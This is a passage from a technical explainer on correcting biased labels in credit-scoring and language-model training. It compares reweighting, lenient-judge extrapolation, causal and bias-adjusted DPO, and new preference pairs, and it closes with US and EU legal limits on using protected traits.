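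## Whether biased labels can be corrected

Suppose the lender audits its model and finds that it favours group A. Telling the model to be fair worked in some mortgage audits and failed in others, so the lender may prefer to correct the training by choosing a different label, adjusting the data or altering the loss. The clearest successes come from tests in which researchers added the bias themselves and so knew exactly what to remove.

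### Predicting results and setting the cut-off later

The simplest correction is to train on repayments instead of the officers' verdicts. The lender must then decide how to handle its own priorities. Suppose a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good borrower. It could give defaults four times the weight during training. Alternatively, it could train a model to predict repayment as accurately as possible, then approve only applicants whose predicted chance is at least

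cost of a default / (cost of a default + cost of a wrongful refusal) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares these approaches. If training fits the data perfectly, they lead to the same decisions, because the weighted model's output passes 50% exactly when the true chance of repayment passes 80%. But training usually includes penalties that pull predictions towards the middle. If weighted training gives nearly the same score to an applicant with a 70% chance of repayment and one with a 90% chance, no later cut-off can separate them.

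Gans proves that training a model neutrally is at least as good for any later decision as building priorities into the training. The proof assumes that building in priorities makes extra information less valuable to the learner, which can be false for some common weightings. Building in priorities can also be better if people find it hard to turn probabilities into decisions, because it saves them that step.

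Supervised fine-tuning fits this advice because it reproduces the rates in its training data. DPO with a small β exaggerates those rates, and KTO builds priorities into training through its weights.

A neutral prediction of a biased label is still biased. If a lender records a late payment as a default for group B but overlooks it for group A, even a perfectly calibrated model will learn that difference.

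### Using lenient judges to estimate missing results

Repayment records also leave out everyone the officers refused. A lender could approve some of these people to see whether they repay, but existing differences in how officers decide can sometimes provide the same information.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants before trial. Only released defendants could miss a court date or be rearrested, the two outcomes the researchers count as misconduct. The courts assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

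If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the rate for all defendants. No judge released everybody, but some released 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues therefore measured how the misconduct rate varied with judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

A lender could do the same with its officers:

| Officer's approval rate | Share of approved borrowers who repaid |
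|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% (estimated) | 50% |

This method requires the lender to assign files to officers at random. The trend must also continue beyond the most lenient officer. Officers must affect repayment only by approving or refusing loans. If they also set interest rates, the method could fail, because a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay.

#### Correcting the inputs as well

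Estimating the missing results does not by itself make a model fair. Arnold and colleagues measure discrimination as the difference in predicted risk between Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, this difference is

Δ = Σ Γ_k · β_k

Here β_k is the model's weight on input k (unrelated to the β in DPO), and Γ_k is how much higher that input is for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

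Suppose the lender's records show, on average, 0.4 more missed payments for members of group B than for equally reliable members of group A, perhaps because earlier lenders gave group B worse terms. If the model adds five points of risk for each missed payment, the difference raises group B's risk scores by two points on average. The remedy is to subtract 0.4 from the count for everyone in group B, correct the other inputs in the same way, and refit the model.

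| Model | Extra risk predicted for Black defendants | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 percentage points | 0.24 |
| Corrected for missing results only | Almost unchanged | 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for missing results and inputs | None | 12.1% lower |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from estimating the missing results, and the gain in fairness came from correcting the inputs. When the researchers corrected the inputs using only released defendants, the remaining discrimination was small and statistically insignificant. A lender without randomly assigned officers might therefore still benefit from correcting its inputs.

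The method treats recorded misconduct as actual misconduct. If police rearrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the method will preserve that bias. However, Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which should depend less on policing.

A language model that reads a covering letter has no list of numerical inputs to correct. For such models, the researchers suggest estimating the average gap and subtracting it from the affected group's predictions. This removes the average gap but doesn't show which applicants' predictions are wrong.

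### Reweighting the archive

If the lender has only decisions, it can change how much each one counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from an assumption about how the bias arose. They suppose that the decision-makers tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible given a certain amount of bias. The true labels then follow from the recorded ones through a simple set of weights:

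weight of an approval = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a refusal = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

Each group has its own λ, which starts at zero. The developer trains a model, measures the difference in approval rates, raises λ for a group the model approves too rarely, and trains again.

For the lender's archive, this procedure gives group B a λ of 0.41. Each of the group's 400 approvals then has a weight of 0.6 and each of its 600 refusals a weight of 0.4, so the weights for each outcome total 240. Group A's λ of −0.41 also balances its approvals and refusals. A model fine-tuned on the weighted data approves half of each group.

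Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a slightly different mix of applicants. The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the developer's chosen fairness rule. Equalising approval rates therefore corrects the bias only if the groups deserve equal approval rates. This lender's groups do deserve equal rates, but a developer couldn't learn that from its archive of decisions.

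*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proposes a different weighting, which makes the ratio of approvals to refusals the same in group B as in group A. Each approval from group B would count 2.25 times, and the model would approve 60% of both groups. Both weightings close the gap, but they produce different approval rates. The archive can't show which rate is right, because it doesn't reveal whether the officers were just too harsh on group B or also too generous to group A.

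Small errors in the weights matter more if the lender then uses DPO. Suppose reweighting leaves group A at 52% and group B at 48%. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, DPO turns this into 69% and 31%. BCO's optional weighting would not help, because it doesn't compare groups.

#### How well reweighting worked

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five public datasets with four definitions of fairness. In 15 of the 20 tests, it came closer to meeting the definition than ordinary training and two other corrections did. On census data about income, it reduced the violation of equal selection rates from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%.

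These error rates measure disagreement with the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, some of the added "errors" may be corrections, but the datasets contain no better labels to check against.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Jiang and Nachum took a standard set of handwritten digits, chose 20% of the training images at random and relabelled them as "2". They then measured accuracy against the true labels:

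| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Altered labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Altered labels, best alternative correction | 94.05% |
| Altered labels, reweighted | 96.16% |

Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had given the method the correct proportion of 2s among the digits, 10%. The equivalent for a lender would be knowing how many members of each group deserved a loan.

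### One pattern with two explanations

In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. They considered two explanations. In one, the difference is real and results from past discrimination, such as unequal incomes, which makes it historical bias. In the other, women are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks give men more time to pay, so the records are unfair to women. The researchers call this measurement bias, which is a form of label bias.

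They trained an ordinary classifier on the simulated records and tried several remedies. In the measurement-bias case, they judged the results against women's and men's true creditworthiness, which a real bank couldn't observe.

| Remedy | If the difference is real | If the records are unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove gender from the files | Equalises approval rates | Removes the bias |
| Set cut-offs that equalise approval rates | Equalises approval rates, but costs more accuracy as the bias grows | Removes the bias |
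| Set cut-offs that approve equal shares of the men and women recorded as repaying | Works without lowering overall accuracy, but makes some other measures of fairness worse | Fails, although the model looks fair when judged by the records |

The two successes in the last column depend on how Baumann and colleagues built the simulation. Removing gender worked because nothing else in the files was related to it, which is rarely true of real files. Equalising approval rates worked because the clerks' unfairness lowered every woman's score by the same amount. The researchers warn that equalising rates would work less well if the unfairness varied with other details.

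Removing gender from the data can even cause bias. In a second simulation, of college admissions, test scores understated one group's ability. A model given each applicant's group learned to compensate, but a model without that information treated the group unfairly.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reuses this simulation and points out that historical bias and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent in it. Both subtract a fixed amount from one group's score. The subtraction represents a real disadvantage in people's lives if the bias is historical and an error in the bank's records if it is measurement bias, but the resulting data look the same. The bank therefore has to decide which explanation to believe before it can choose a remedy.

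#### Which applicants the officers misjudged

*Recovering from Biased Data* proves that a rule called equal opportunity can, under certain conditions, recover the best possible classifier from biased labels. The rule requires a model to approve the same share of the applicants recorded as good in each group. This seems to contradict a result from Baumann and colleagues' simulation, in which the same remedy failed when the records were unfair.

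The difference probably comes from which applicants the biased labels affect. Suppose 500 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay, and the officers wrongly refused 100 of them at random. The 400 they approved are a representative sample of those who would repay, so equal opportunity is a meaningful test. A perfect model approves all 400, just as it approves everyone in group A who would repay.

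A five-point penalty on everyone in group B is different because it changes the decision only for borderline applicants. Only the stronger applicants in the group would then be recorded as good. A model could approve all of them and satisfy equal opportunity while still refusing every borderline applicant.

*Recovering from Biased Data* also shows that a stricter rule can do harm. Equalised odds adds the requirement that a model approve the same share of the applicants recorded as bad in each group. In the example with random refusals, 100 of the 600 group B applicants recorded as bad are actually good. A perfect model approves those 100 but none of the bad applicants in group A, so it would count as unfair under this rule.

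The lender would need its officers' original scores, or a second review of some refused files, to find out which kind of error the officers made.

### Adjusting DPO for context

Corrections can also go into the loss function. Two methods from 2026 try to remove unwanted influences on the labels, whereas preference matching only reproduces the recorded split between approvals and rejections.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses confounders, which are circumstances that influence both the data and the judgements. Suppose one branch of the bank serves mostly group B and has a small lending budget. Its refusals may result from the budget, but a model trained without branch data could treat the refusals as evidence about the applicants.

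The method adds a context u, such as the branch, to the prompt and averages the DPO loss over K contexts:

−(1/K) · Σ log σ(β log(π(chosen | x, u) / π_ref(chosen | x, u)) − β log(π(rejected | x, u) / π_ref(rejected | x, u)))

The theory assumes that the developer has recorded every circumstance that affects the prompts, responses and labels. An unrecorded sales target would break this assumption. If officers at every branch treated group B more harshly, averaging over branches would leave that bias in place.

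The loss also reuses each recorded choice in every context, so a refusal from the branch with the small budget becomes an example of refusing the same applicant at every other branch. This should teach the model to ignore the branch, but it doesn't estimate what the other branches would have decided.

Le and colleagues tested the method on three small models. On held-out pairs from Reddit, where the context was the discussion forum, the trained models ranked the preferred response higher 64% of the time, compared with 59% to 61% for DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the improvement was 1 to 3 percentage points. When another model judged the written answers, the method beat DPO in five of six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points, and lost the sixth by 0.7. None of these tests measured bias between groups.

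### Giving the bias its own parameter

Ferrara and colleagues, whose experiment with signed responses showed DPO amplifying a preference for certain names, also proposed a correction called Bias-Adjusted DPO. The developer names an attribute that should not matter, such as a woman's name in the signature. Each annotator k then gets a parameter θ_k for how strongly they favour it. The loss for one pair is

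−log σ(u + θ_k · [δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)])

where u is the usual DPO difference in implicit rewards, and δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. Training adjusts the policy and the θ values together.

If an annotator has a θ of 1 and chooses the response with the favoured name, bias explains part of the choice, so the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the annotator chooses the other response despite the bias, the weight is 0.73.

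After ordinary DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a 0.97 probability of signing with a woman's name. With the correction, the probability was 0.49, close to the reference model's 0.47. Across two models and two attributes, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused, and a reward model rated the answers about as highly. A single θ shared by all annotators worked almost as well as a separate θ for each.

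Results with real annotators were weaker, partly because nobody knows the right answer. DPO made a small Qwen model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the correction removed about half of that increase. Some longer answers are better, so removing the whole increase might not have been an improvement.

#### Applying the correction to loan decisions

Using the applicant's group as the attribute would have no effect on an archive of decisions. "Approve" and "Reject" for one file concern the same applicant, so δ is equal for both responses and the correction cancels out. The lender would instead have to define the attribute as "approves someone from group B".

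Ferrara and colleagues prove that no method can recover annotators' average bias from their labels alone, because the labels look the same whether everyone is biased towards an attribute or the attribute deserves to be preferred. The labels can show how annotators' biases differ from one another, provided the annotators judged enough of the same pairs.

The lender's officers approved 40% of group B, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.41. In the loss, this figure has to be split between the officers' bias and what the model should learn. Each row below shows a different split, and all of them fit the archive equally well. The last column assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model with even odds of approval.

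| Assumed bias (θ) | Preference left for the model to learn | Model's approval rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | 2% |
| −0.41 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.81 | 0.41 | 98% |

The model approves 98% of group A in every row. The top row shows the result if we assume the officers were unbiased, and the bottom row shows the result if we assume the groups deserve equal treatment. The middle row shows the default, where the method keeps the reference model's rate and a gap of 48 points remains. If the developer wants a different target, they have to choose it themselves.

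An archive may not show how officers differ, because only one officer usually reviews each file. A strict officer could have the same approval rate as a more lenient colleague who received weaker applications.

### New pairs and biases that spread

A developer can also leave the old labels unchanged and train on new examples of fair behaviour. An early attempt, *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), used more than 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion, each with a biased and an unbiased response. Allam wrote some by hand, generated others with GPT-4 and reviewed them, then trained Microsoft's Phi-2 on the pairs. The best version used a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting.

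The model's accuracy on BBQ's stereotype questions rose from 50% to 65%. Its overall toxicity score on BOLD improved slightly, from 0.020 to 0.018. But the score worsened for text about race (from 0.0144 to 0.0164) and religion (from 0.047 to 0.061), although the training pairs covered both subjects.

Training against one bias can also affect others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to train versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters on BBQ's gender questions, then tested the models on nine kinds of bias. Overall accuracy improved for most of them, so that measure alone would have suggested the training was a success.

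The models also showed what is called bias spillover on ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. All three became significantly worse at questions about physical appearance, and accuracy also fell on some questions about sexual orientation and disability.

The training data may have contributed. Half of the gender questions contained enough information to identify a person, so the pairs made from them rewarded naming someone. This may have led the models to name someone when answering ambiguous questions on other subjects too.

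Ferrara and colleagues also found that correcting for only one of the two biases in their data left the other in the model and removed only part of the targeted bias. A lender that corrects a racial gap should therefore check again for gaps by sex, age and disability, especially among borderline applicants.

### What a lender has to add

The records alone can't distinguish a biased label from a real difference between groups, so every correction needs outside information. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels obey a fairness rule. Arnold and colleagues use the random assignment of judges, and Allam's new pairs reflect the author's judgement of what is fair.

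New data can replace some of these assumptions. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. Such people may be hard to find, but a lender could use repayments instead. If it lent to 200 randomly chosen applicants from group B and half of them repaid, it would know the group's repayment rate to within about seven percentage points. It would still have to record repayments fairly.

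### Legal limits on using protected traits

Most of these corrections require the lender to know each applicant's group. Arnold and colleagues say the legal status of their method in the United States is unclear. Leaving a biased model alone may make the lender liable for disparate impact (harming a group through a practice that looks neutral), but adjusting the model's inputs by race may make it liable for disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their race). Jiang and Nachum argue that reweighting is safer than changing labels, because changing labels might count as training on falsified data.

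The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Act. This would weaken the legal reason to correct a gap between groups, but would not make corrections based on race any safer legally. The EU AI Act is more permissive about data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not expressly allow different cut-offs for different groups. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception for sensitive data, so lenders in both the US and the EU need to check which rules are in force before using protected traits in a correction.
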